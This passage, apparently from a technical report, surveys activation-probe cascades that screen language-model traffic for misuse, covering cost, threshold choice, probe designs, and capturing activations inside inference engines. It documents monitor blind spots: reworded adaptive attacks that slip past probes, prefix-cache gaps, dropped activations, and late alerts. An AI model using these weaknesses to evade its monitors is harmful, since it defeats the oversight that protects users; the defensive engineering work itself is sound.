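Suppose the first stage of a cascade costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second stage costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *p* of all exchanges. Every exchange incurs the first cost and a share *p* also incurs the second, so the average cost is:

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With *c*₂ set to 1, the average compute is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77% of the total, which matches the share Anthropic reports. Eliminating the second stage's compute would have cut the total by only 23%, so any large reduction had to come from the first stage.

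Using a probe as the first stage adds almost no compute because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a simple probe that uses every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe's count excludes the work of extracting the activations from the serving software.

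The average compute falls from 0.433 to 0.055 when *c*₁ is close to zero and *p* is 5.5%. This 7.9-fold reduction is in line with the roughly eightfold saving Anthropic measured. Part of the reduction came from the lower escalation rate. A first stage that used no compute but still escalated 10% of traffic would have reduced the average only 4.3-fold.

Much of the earlier saving, however, came from an updated classifier rather than from the cascade. Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade reduced compute 5.4-fold, and Anthropic attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. That classifier was a version of the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran on an improved inference pipeline. In the table's units, the update would have reduced compute from 150 to about 50, and adding the first stage then reduced it to 27.8. This second reduction is only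 1.8-fold. The formula predicts 2.3-fold, but its inputs are approximate, and it may omit some of the compute that a real system uses. A team that copied only the cascade from the paper would get the smaller part of the saving.

The formula also leaves out delay. A second-stage classifier has no cache for a conversation it hasn't been following, so it must process the whole conversation before it can check an escalated exchange. During that time, the system must either pause the stream or keep showing text that the second stage has not checked. If processing takes half a second and the system pauses, escalating 5.5% of exchanges would add less than 0.03 seconds on average, but every affected user would wait the full half-second. Anthropic's paper on the cascade reports relative compute but no delays in seconds, so an outside team would have to measure the delay itself.

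### Which exchanges to escalate

Anthropic's cascade escalates everything that scores above one threshold. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for prompts sent to Google's Gemini. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Only prompts that score between the two go to a larger language model, which makes the decision.

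To choose the thresholds, the team started from a system that sent every validation prompt to the larger model. It then worked inwards from the lowest and highest scores, reassigning prompts to the probe. At each step, it made the change that added the least error per call to the larger model avoided. Some changes reduced the error because the probe was right about some prompts that the larger model got wrong.

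The best results came from deferring about 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%). The team also reports that a cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost. If every query cost the same, deferring 8% of them would cost about 1/12 as much as using Flash for everything. The 8% and 1/50 figures may come from different threshold settings, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average, which is plausible because the tests included prompts of around a million tokens.

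The cost advantage is much clearer than the accuracy advantage, since the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. A more expensive second stage didn't help. Flash gave better results than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the team ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. The experiments also covered only prompts, so they don't show how well the cascade would work on an answer that is still being generated.

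In production, when harmful prompts are rare, most of the prompts that the probe confidently flags may still be harmless. The upper threshold keeps the larger model from correcting these false alarms. Sending the flagged prompts to the larger model would add little compute, since there are so few. A single threshold therefore seems better for a filter that blocks users, unless the larger model often clears real attacks that the probe has caught.

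McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a cascade on a different task, recognising conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent a chosen percentage closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. A cascade that sent only 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters performed as well as that model did when it ran on all of them. The cascade typically matched monitors that were better than the probe while using a third to a half of the compute. It did not beat the strongest monitor, a prompted model with 70 billion parameters.

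Half of the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so scores near the median were a reasonable place to look for doubtful cases. In live traffic with one harmful exchange in 100,000, a conversation with the median score is harmless. A production team would have to escalate high scores instead, and could escalate far fewer than 40% of conversations.

The probe in this study would have been a poor filter on its own. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. It did much better at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are too high for blocking but can be acceptable in a first stage, where a false positive only uses extra compute. If the probe's compute is negligible, escalating 20% of conversations to a second stage still saves four-fifths of the compute needed to run that stage on every conversation.

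OpenAI's first stage classifies content by subject instead of looking for signs of harm. The company's 2025 system card for GPT-5, as quoted by Anthropic, describes "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content concerns biology. Only content that does goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute. A small model can probably recognise biology more reliably than a dangerous request, especially a carefully worded one. But the escalation rate can't fall much below the share of traffic that concerns biology, because even a student's question about cell division goes to the second stage. A first stage trained to detect harm could clear most of those questions.

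### What the first stage misses

The second stage of a cascade cannot catch a harmful exchange that the first stage has cleared. If the first stage has recall *r*₁, and the second flags a share *r*₂ of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the cascade's recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂. Two stages at 95% each catch only about 90% together. False-positive rates also multiply, which is one advantage of a cascade. If the first stage wrongly escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the final false-positive rate is 0.05%.

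Lowering the first stage's threshold raises its recall but also its escalation rate. When the first stage is a probe, total compute is nearly proportional to that rate, so doubling it from 5.5% to 11% would raise the relative compute of Anthropic's final system from 3.5 to about 7. That is still only a quarter of the compute the earlier two-stage cascade used. The increase is worthwhile if the extra escalations catch attacks that the probe would otherwise clear.

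Anthropic found that its probe and its separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores helps on escalated exchanges. The final system gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45, and in offline tests a similar combination stopped more attacks than either one alone. The classifier doesn't run on exchanges that the probe clears, so the system misses some attacks that the classifier would have caught.

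These misses are hard to find in live traffic. In the hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, a first stage with 95% recall clears 50 harmful exchanges a day. If engineers sent a random 1% of the cleared exchanges to the second stage, the sample would contain one harmful exchange every two days on average. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the second stage would also raise about 500 false flags a day, so reviewers would have to read roughly 1,000 flags to find one miss.

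Developers use stored attacks to set the first classifier's threshold. For its two-stage cascade, Anthropic chose a threshold at which the first classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from its internal attack tests. The company knows the first stage's recall on attacks its testers have already tried, but has much less evidence about new ones. A monitor that runs after the conversation may catch new attacks that the first stage missed, as long as it doesn't rely on that stage to choose what it reads.

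## Training probes that hold up on real traffic

An activation probe can serve as the first stage of a cascade using very little compute, provided that it catches most misuse and seldom flags anything else. Research probes typically classify a short, finished text once, but a production probe has to classify an answer while the model is still writing it, sometimes after the user has pasted in more than half a million tokens of code.

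### The linear probe

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activation vector *x* for a token, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

The formula *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) converts the score *z* to a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. To train the probe, engineers run labelled text through the model, store the activations and adjust *w* and *b* to reduce a loss, which is −log *p* for harmful text and −log(1 − *p*) for harmless text. The model's own weights do not change. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats this procedure, applied to one layer, as the baseline for newer methods.

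The probe needs little arithmetic because it does only one multiplication and one addition for each entry of the vector. Anthropic estimated that an all-layer probe takes 377,000 operations per token, based on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. At two operations per parameter, the model needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001%.

The early probes took little compute but were fairly weak. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic's forerunner to the cascade, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Anthropic's later probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a classifier a third the size of Haiku. Anthropic tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges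 from human attackers, at thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it read every layer, and more when it read fewer. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. That exchange is labeled 1 and the other 0. Ordinary training applies the label to every token, so the probe receives identical activations with opposite labels throughout the shared paragraph, and the best it can do is predict 0.5 for harmless text.

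A streaming filter stops the answer at the first score above the threshold, so a single odd token can cause a false alarm in an answer of several thousand tokens.

Anthropic made two changes to the training. It averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +8, the 16-token average is about −1.4, so a threshold of 0 doesn't flag the text. Averaging also delays detection slightly. When the text turns harmful and the scores jump from −2 to +2, the average doesn't pass 0 until the ninth harmful token.

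In production, Anthropic replaces this average with an exponential moving average, *m*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁, in which α sets how quickly old scores fade. The software then stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Anthropic didn't try training with the moving average, so the probe's scores are smoothed slightly differently in production than in training.

The other change was to the loss. Instead of counting every token equally, Anthropic weighted the loss at each token by

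*w*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. A small τ concentrates the loss on the highest scores, and a large one spreads it evenly. Anthropic used τ = 1, at which a token with a score of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −5. In the nerve-agent exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening paragraph a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it gives the dangerous part a high one. In the harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on whichever tokens look most suspicious, and these are the ones that would have caused a false alarm.

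Anthropic tested the probe with both changes, with each alone and with neither. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best. Anthropic trained on about a quarter of its exchanges and found no benefit from adding more, perhaps because a linear probe has too few parameters for the extra data to improve it.

This test cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it is no guide to how the probe behaves on much longer ones.

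### When the prompt is a million tokens long

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained cyberattack probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

One of the designs they tested was an attention probe. It first passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector *y*, then uses two learned vectors, *v* and *q*. The product *v* · *y* measures how harmful the token looks, and *q* · *y* determines how much it counts:

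score = Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ) (*v* · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ)

A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add their scores. Running it on a stream takes little compute, because the software only keeps two running sums for each head and updates them with each new token.

The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks because the harmless tokens diluted the harmful ones. Suppose a request has 100 harmful tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, they hold 15,000 / 15,900, or 94%, of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they hold 1.6%. A probe trained only on short prompts can do well without learning to weight harmful tokens more heavily than this. The probe undertriggered on long inputs, since it also flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although the paper at one point describes the fault as overtriggering.

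| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling-window attention, 20 heads, scored by maximum | 0.0% | 6.53% |
| Attention, scored by maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
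| Maximum in training and scoring, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |

Training on long prompts cut the misses to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost. The probe itself needs little computation, but the stored activations take up a lot of memory. If each token's activation has 5,000 two-byte numbers, a million-token prompt takes up 10 gigabytes for one layer. The team usually loaded all the training activations once and passed over them 1,000 times. The activations from long prompts didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out.

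The alternative was to change the probe. Rolling-window attention calculates the attention score separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. A harmful request is weighed only against nearby tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. After training on short prompts alone, this design missed 3.03% of the long attacks. Most of the percentages in that column are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks. If that is its size, the difference between 3.03% and 1.34% is about four prompts. That is weak evidence for spending 22 times as much, especially since a team would spend it again for every design it tries.

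Three variants missed no long attacks. Instead of averaging, each head takes the highest value of *v* · *y* anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maxima. Other tokens can't dilute a maximum, but a longer prompt has more tokens that could produce a false spike. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false spike, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a prompt of 900,000 tokens a 59% chance. The three variants flagged between 6.53% and 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, which rules them out as blocking filters. Averaging over ten tokens is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms.

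The linear probe with a moving average resembles Anthropic's, but its poor result of 13.55% does not measure how well the probe used to guard Claude performs. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on a plain average over the whole prompt, without the weighted loss, and it read one layer instead of all of them. The figure is still a reason for caution about using that scoring rule on long prompts.

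### Architecture before seeds

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Probes with the same design and data can perform quite differently with different seeds. Because a probe is so small, Kramár and colleagues could train each design with 100 seeds and keep the probe with the lowest weighted error on the validation data.

The chosen seed reduced the weighted error on the test data by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, compared with the median seed. A few erratic designs raised that average, and the median design gained only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered far more. With median seeds, the best design had an error of 2.5%, while the linear probe that averages over all tokens had 6.4%, a difference 13 times the median design's gain from choosing a seed.

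For many designs, one of the 100 seeds did much better on the test data than the seed the team had picked. The team couldn't have known which one, because choosing a seed by its test results would have invalidated the test. A validation set closer to real traffic might have led them to a better seed, so building one may be a better use of time than training another hundred probes.

Seeds also complicate comparisons between designs. The team repeatedly resampled its results to estimate how often one design would beat another, given 100 seeds of each to choose from. Rolling-window attention beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time. It beat a design from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with a language model, 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

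AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. It closed about half the gap between that probe's test error and the lowest error the team thought possible, and both designs the team kept ended up using something like the maximum over tokens. However, an early drop in error probably came from lucky random seeds, and the final designs improved less on the test data than the search had suggested. The team reduced the effect of luck by scoring each candidate with several seeds.

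A typical academic benchmark would not have shown any of this. The ordinary attention probe did very well on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source. A team that chose its probe based on those results could have deployed one that missed seven out of eight attacks in long prompts.

### A million labelled chunks

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, published in November 2026, addresses a different weakness, the coarse labels. In a long session with a coding agent, a user may make nine ordinary requests and one harmful one, which the model may refuse. A single label for the session doesn't show which part was harmful. Alfano and colleagues wanted the probe's score to rise at the harmful request and fall again if the model declined, so the system would intervene only when necessary.

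They therefore divided each session into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled the chunks separately. They used one language model to choose the boundaries, then several model calls to answer a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk. A chunk got a label only if every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict, and unlabelled chunks stayed in the data as context. The training set had 52,387 sessions, 2.1 billion tokens and just over a million labelled chunks, of which about 234,000 were harmful. Slightly more than half of the sessions came from deployment data, and the rest from an automated attacker and outside vendors.

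The probe reads one layer of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. A small network compresses the 5,120 numbers in each activation to 64 features. These feed a minGRU, a simple recurrent network, which carries a memory of 128 numbers from token to token:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *c*ₜ

The network computes both the new content *c*ₜ and the gate *g*ₜ from the current token's features. The probe learns when to keep each of its 128 numbers and when to overwrite it. If *g* were constant, this would be an exponential moving average like the one Anthropic uses. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters, over 90% of them in the first compression step.

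Alfano and colleagues adapted Anthropic's loss weighting and applied it within each chunk. They set τ to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens.

They compared the probe with three language models that read the text, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The settings in the table are targets for the share of harmless validation sessions that each monitor could flag.

| Result on test data | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
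|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% | 1.59% | 0.85% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

The headline comparison of 93.1% to 72.7% somewhat favors Iris, because Iris also flagged more of the harmless chunks. Iris still did better across the whole range of false-positive rates up to 10%. When the task is only to detect whether a session contains misuse, its lead shrinks to 1.5 percentage points at the looser setting but is about 15 points at the stricter one, which is closer to what a blocking filter needs.

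The test labels came from the same automated process as the training labels. Iris had seen a million examples labelled by that process, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk, so part of Iris's lead may come from familiarity with the labeller. The labels also contain mistakes. Iris flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless sessions but 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, and when the researchers read some of these flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful.

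In a controlled comparison, the same recurrent probe was trained once on chunk labels and once on session labels. Each version was scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only false-positive rates up to 10%. At one typical setting, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900, but session labels gave a slightly better score for recognising harmful sessions, at 0.958 against 0.947. Chunk labels are therefore worth collecting if the system will interrupt or redirect the model at a particular moment. A monitor that only sends sessions to a reviewer can probably do without them.

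Unlike Anthropic's linear probe, Iris kept improving as the researchers added labels and had not clearly plateaued at a million chunks. With 10,000 chunks, the recurrent probe was about as good as a simpler one that scored each token separately. It was better at locating harm only when trained on more data, so a team with few labels may gain nothing from the recurrent design.

### How OpenAI's probe compares

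OpenAI also uses probes, and lists them as "Layer 0" of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described how the company trains them in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, in November 2026. Alfano and colleagues summarise the design alongside the others:

| Probe | Processing of each token | Combination across tokens | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Moving average | Per turn |
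| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Attention within windows, then the maximum | Per conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention with decay | Per turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent memory | Per chunk |

OpenAI's probe uses the same kind of attention as the probe that failed on Gemini's long prompts, but adds decay, which presumably gives older tokens less weight and those far back in the conversation very little. That should limit dilution, and it might also let the score fall after a refusal.

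Alfano and colleagues tested an attention probe without decay on their own data. At the 5% setting, it caught 88.4% of harmful chunks but flagged 16.73% of harmless ones, the highest rate of any monitor they tested. A likely reason is that its running sums keep earlier text at full weight, so one harmful request can keep the score high through the harmless work that follows. Because this probe had no decay and was trained on chunk labels, its results are weak evidence of how well OpenAI's probe performs.

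### Doing with fewer labels

Few teams have a million labels, and for rare kinds of misconduct there may be only a handful of real examples. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, tests probes for spam and dishonesty in that situation. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Having a language model write variations on the positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although too many variations made the probe worse.

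A team can also build detectors without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons whose activity seemed to track harmful content and used them as detectors. These generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They may be useful for detecting a new kind of harm while a team is still collecting data.

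### What still gets through

Probes do worse on real use than on synthetic tests. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions from the automated attacker but only 72.7% of those from deployment data, and it flagged harmless deployment sessions about six times as often as harmless synthetic ones. A developer who had tested only on synthetic sessions would have greatly overestimated how well Iris works in deployment.

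Some alerts also come late. At the looser setting, Iris raised its first alert before the first harmful chunk in 10% of 2,828 harmful test sessions, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%. In the other 6%, it raised no alert. A late alert may be nearly useless when an agent can delete files.

Deliberate attacks remain the largest weakness. The rolling-window probe for Gemini missed 2.41% of attacks that used publicly known techniques, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 8.74%. But when another model had reworded requests to evade detection, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

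Iris did better against recorded attacks. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded, while with it 0.56% succeeded and escaped a flag by the end of the model's turn. For 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours, however, at least one successful attack went unflagged. Shade had also received no feedback from the probe, so it could not learn what Iris would miss.

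## Reading activations inside an inference engine

Researchers usually collect activations with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen layer finishes. The hook receives the layer's output as a table with one row of numbers per token. When a program runs one prompt at a time, row 5 always belongs to token 5 of that prompt, and saving it takes a line or two of code. Inside vLLM or SGLang, the same hook may not run, or it can collect another user's activations or numbers unlike any in the probe's training data.

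*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that handles these problems for vLLM. An engineer lists the layers, token positions and probes in a short configuration file, and the library captures the activations at those layers and positions while the model generates. It includes no trained probes, so the engineer has to supply them.

### Matching rows to requests

Under continuous batching, the engine joins the tokens of all the requests in a step into one table. A request usually contributes one row while generating an answer but many during prefill, and the engine splits long prompts into chunks that it processes over several steps. Because requests join and leave between steps, Undercurrent has to match each row to its request at every step.

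For each request, the library needs the number of tokens already computed (*c*), the number scheduled for this step (*n*) and the length of the prompt in tokens (*P*). It goes through the requests in the order the engine joined them, keeping an offset that starts at 0 and grows by *n* after each request. Counting from 0, token ℓ of a request's scheduled tokens is in row offset + ℓ, and its position in the conversation is *c* + ℓ. If that position is below *P*, the token belongs to the prompt. Otherwise it is generated token number *c* + ℓ − *P*.

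Suppose request A has a 5-token prompt and is generating its answer, with 7 tokens computed so far. Request B has a 7-token prompt. The engine processed the first 4 of B's tokens in an earlier step and has now scheduled the other 3.

| Row | Request | Position | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 7 + 0 = 7 | Generated token 2 (7 − 5) |
| 1 | B | 4 + 0 = 4 | Prompt |
| 2 | B | 4 + 1 = 5 | Prompt |
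| 3 | B | 4 + 2 = 6 | Last token of the prompt |

Here, a probe that reads the last prompt token must read row 3. In the next step both requests are generating, and the table has only two rows. Row 1, which held the fifth token of B's prompt, now holds the first token of B's answer. If A had just finished, B's token would be in row 0 instead. A mistake in this bookkeeping could block one user's answer because of what another user wrote, so Undercurrent raises an error if it finds a request it doesn't recognise.

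The library also creates a separate copy of the probe for each request. It rejects any probe whose code keeps a list or dictionary that all copies would share, because sharing it could mix data from different conversations.

Some research probes can't run while the model is generating its answer, even if the engine tracks every activation correctly. For example, a probe may be trained on the answer's last token, which the engine can't identify until the answer has ended.

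Speculative decoding complicates the bookkeeping further. A small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so a generating request has several rows, some for tokens that the engine later rejects. Alfano and colleagues used speculative decoding with up to eight draft tokens when they tested the speed of their Iris probe. Because Iris carries a memory from token to token, the serving code has to restore that memory to its state before the first rejected token.

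### When the hook reads the wrong tensor

Most probes read the residual stream, a running total for each token to which every layer adds its results. In vLLM's version of Llama-type models, a layer returns its newest contribution and the total so far as two separate tensors, and the next layer adds them as part of its first operation. Fusing the addition with that operation makes the model faster.

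A naive hook takes only the first of the two tensors, which holds the newest contribution. If one entry of the running total is 5.0 and the newest contribution is 0.3, a probe trained on values like 5.3 receives 0.3. Both tensors have the same shape, so nothing crashes and the probe's score looks ordinary. According to Khatri, the error is about as large as the activation itself.

Undercurrent adds the two tensors and writes the sum to new memory, because vLLM soon overwrites the originals. GPT-2 returns a single, complete tensor, which the library passes on unchanged. If a model returns anything else, the library raises an error.

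*ProbeX*, an open-source project that measures the cost of running linear probes on live servers, found the same pair of tensors in both vLLM and SGLang. It also found that the sum at layer 15 in either engine corresponds to entry 16 in the list of hidden states from Hugging Face Transformers, the library that many researchers use to train probes. An engineer who copied the number across would read the wrong layer. Khatri's training example avoids this error by saving the layer, tensor type and token position in a file beside the probe's weights, then generating the live configuration from that file.

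### When the hook never runs

A GPU normally waits for the CPU to launch each operation, and a decode step consists of many small operations. Inference engines save time by recording the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single command. A hook is Python code that runs on the CPU. It can run while the engine records the graph, but it doesn't run during a replay, which repeats only the GPU operations.

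The easy solution is to switch the graphs off. vLLM-Lens, an open-source plugin for studying models inside vLLM, does this, and Undercurrent's vLLM adapter also works only with graphs off. *ProbeX* found that, with one request running at a time, switching them off increased the time per output token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. The slowdown should be smaller on a busy server, where each launch does work for many requests, but a lightly loaded chat service would become noticeably slower.

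The project's solution is a custom GPU operation that becomes part of the recorded graph. At each replay, it copies the residual stream into a buffer without calling any Python code. The buffer must stay at the same memory address because the graph can't switch to a new one. The measured slowdown was about 0%. The project also tried doing the copying and the probe's arithmetic in a single operation. The combined operation was 4.7 times as fast on large batches but made no difference at the batch sizes typical of decode, so most teams can probably leave the arithmetic to standard software.

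### Models split across GPUs

Many of the models that most need safeguards are too large for one GPU. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the result, and the GPUs then add their parts together. A hook that runs before this addition captures only that GPU's part of the activation. If it runs after the addition on every GPU, it captures the same activation several times.

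Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company captured activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire ran the model on eight GPUs with a modified copy of SGLang. The engineers read the residual stream after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so they didn't have to write code to combine them. vLLM-Lens also reads the combined result and keeps only one GPU's copy.

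Undercurrent isn't yet ready for this kind of model. Khatri has validated it only with a single worker process, and the library won't run with more unless the user overrides the check. With the override, it merges the workers' results and removes duplicates. Until someone validates the override on a large model, the single-worker restriction is probably the library's most serious limitation for production use.

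### Tokens that the engine doesn't recompute

Engines also save work through prefix caching. When a new request begins with text the engine has already processed, such as the operator's instructions or earlier turns of a conversation, the engine reuses the stored keys and values. It can continue the conversation from these, but they aren't the activations the probe reads. If a user adds a 200-token message to a cached conversation of 10,000 tokens, the engine computes activations for only the 200 new tokens, or about 2% of the prompt.

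The engine always recomputes at least the last token of a prompt, because it needs that token's output to choose the next one. *ProbeX* found that a probe reading only the last token was unaffected for this reason. Monitors that read tokens inside the prompt lost 94.4% of their coverage on a workload with many shared prefixes, though this figure will vary with how much text a service's requests have in common. Forcing the engine to recompute everything restored coverage but reduced throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

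The blind spot is less serious if a probe read the cached tokens when the engine first processed them. An activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so prompts that begin with the same tokens produce the same activations for those tokens, apart from small rounding differences. The serving software can therefore save the probe's state with the cached text and restore both together. At four bytes per number, Iris's memory is 512 bytes, so saving it once every 64 tokens of a million-token conversation would take about 8 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the space needed for one layer's activations.

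Alfano and colleagues left prefix caching on in their speed test and set aside up to 64 gibibytes for the probe's stored states. A new version of the probe can't use states saved by an old one, so a team that updates the probe has to recompute the cached conversations or accept that the new version won't have processed their beginnings.

### Getting activations off the GPU

Undercurrent copies each activation it needs from the GPU to the server's main memory and runs the probe on the CPU. For a model with 5,120 numbers per activation, stored in four bytes each, the activation from one layer takes up about 20 kilobytes per token. Serving 64 users at 50 tokens a second each produces 66 megabytes a second, but a single prefill step with 16,384 tokens produces 336 megabytes at once. Even a small copy can cause delay if the model has to wait for it to finish.

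Goodfire avoided the wait by dividing the work into stages. The forward pass quickly copies the activations into a reserved area of GPU memory and adds a short description of them to a queue. Once that copy is complete, a separate thread moves the data to main memory. Another thread splits the mixed batches into individual sequences, joins the chunks of long prompts, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

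The system captured 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens, and those activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At that speed, ten such machines would need about six hours to capture them. Goodfire estimated that a more naive method would take closer to a week on the same hardware.

These figures are weak evidence about the overhead of monitoring live users. Goodfire was collecting data to study the model's internal concepts, so it could prepare all the text beforehand and run only prefill. CUDA graphs matter mostly during decode, so Goodfire had no reason to support them. It also had no users waiting for an answer.

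Live monitoring usually works better when the activations stay on a GPU and the probe runs there. The Iris integration does this and can score up to 16,384 rows in one batch. Khatri lists GPU-based probes among Undercurrent's planned features.

### Inline and asynchronous probes

An inline probe runs as part of generation, so the model can't continue until the probe has finished. This allows the probe to stop a request promptly, but every user pays for its running time. Khatri estimates the delay added to each step as the sum, over all inline probes, of

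*m* × (*t*_c + *t*_p)

where *m* is the number of activations the probe reads in that step, *t*_c is the time to copy one of them and *t*_p is the time to score it.

On a laptop, a probe with a small neural network took about 0.16 milliseconds per activation. Eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or 2.7% of a decode step lasting about 47 milliseconds. The same probes would slow a server much more. If 64 requests share a 20-millisecond step and each has one such probe, running the probes one after another would add about 10 milliseconds, making every step about 50% longer. A server's processor may be faster than a laptop's, but scoring all the requests' activations together on a GPU is a better solution.

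An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue. The engine adds each activation to the queue and keeps generating text while another thread runs the probe on the activations in order. The order matters for probes that keep a memory of earlier activations. Running the probe this way adds little delay, but the model may have written much more text by the time the probe detects a problem.

If the probe is slower than the model, the queue fills up. Undercurrent can then discard the oldest activation, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested all three policies with a queue that held four activations and a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as a decode step.

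| When the queue is full | Activations scored | Activations lost | Median time to the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 529 | 2.67 s |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 505 | 2.69 s |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 5.96 s |
| No probe | – | – | 2.96 s |

The two runs that discarded data finished slightly sooner than the run without a probe, which can only be noise, but the other differences are real. A probe that is half as fast as the model either misses about half of the activations or makes the answer take twice as long.

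Discarding activations may be acceptable for a monitor that collects statistics, but it is risky for a safeguard. Queues fill when the service is busiest, and the lost activations may include those from the few tokens that would have raised an alarm. A probe with a memory, such as Iris, could also give wrong results on the tokens that follow a gap. Undercurrent counts the activations it loses, so a team that discards them can at least set an alert on that number.

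### When the probe fails

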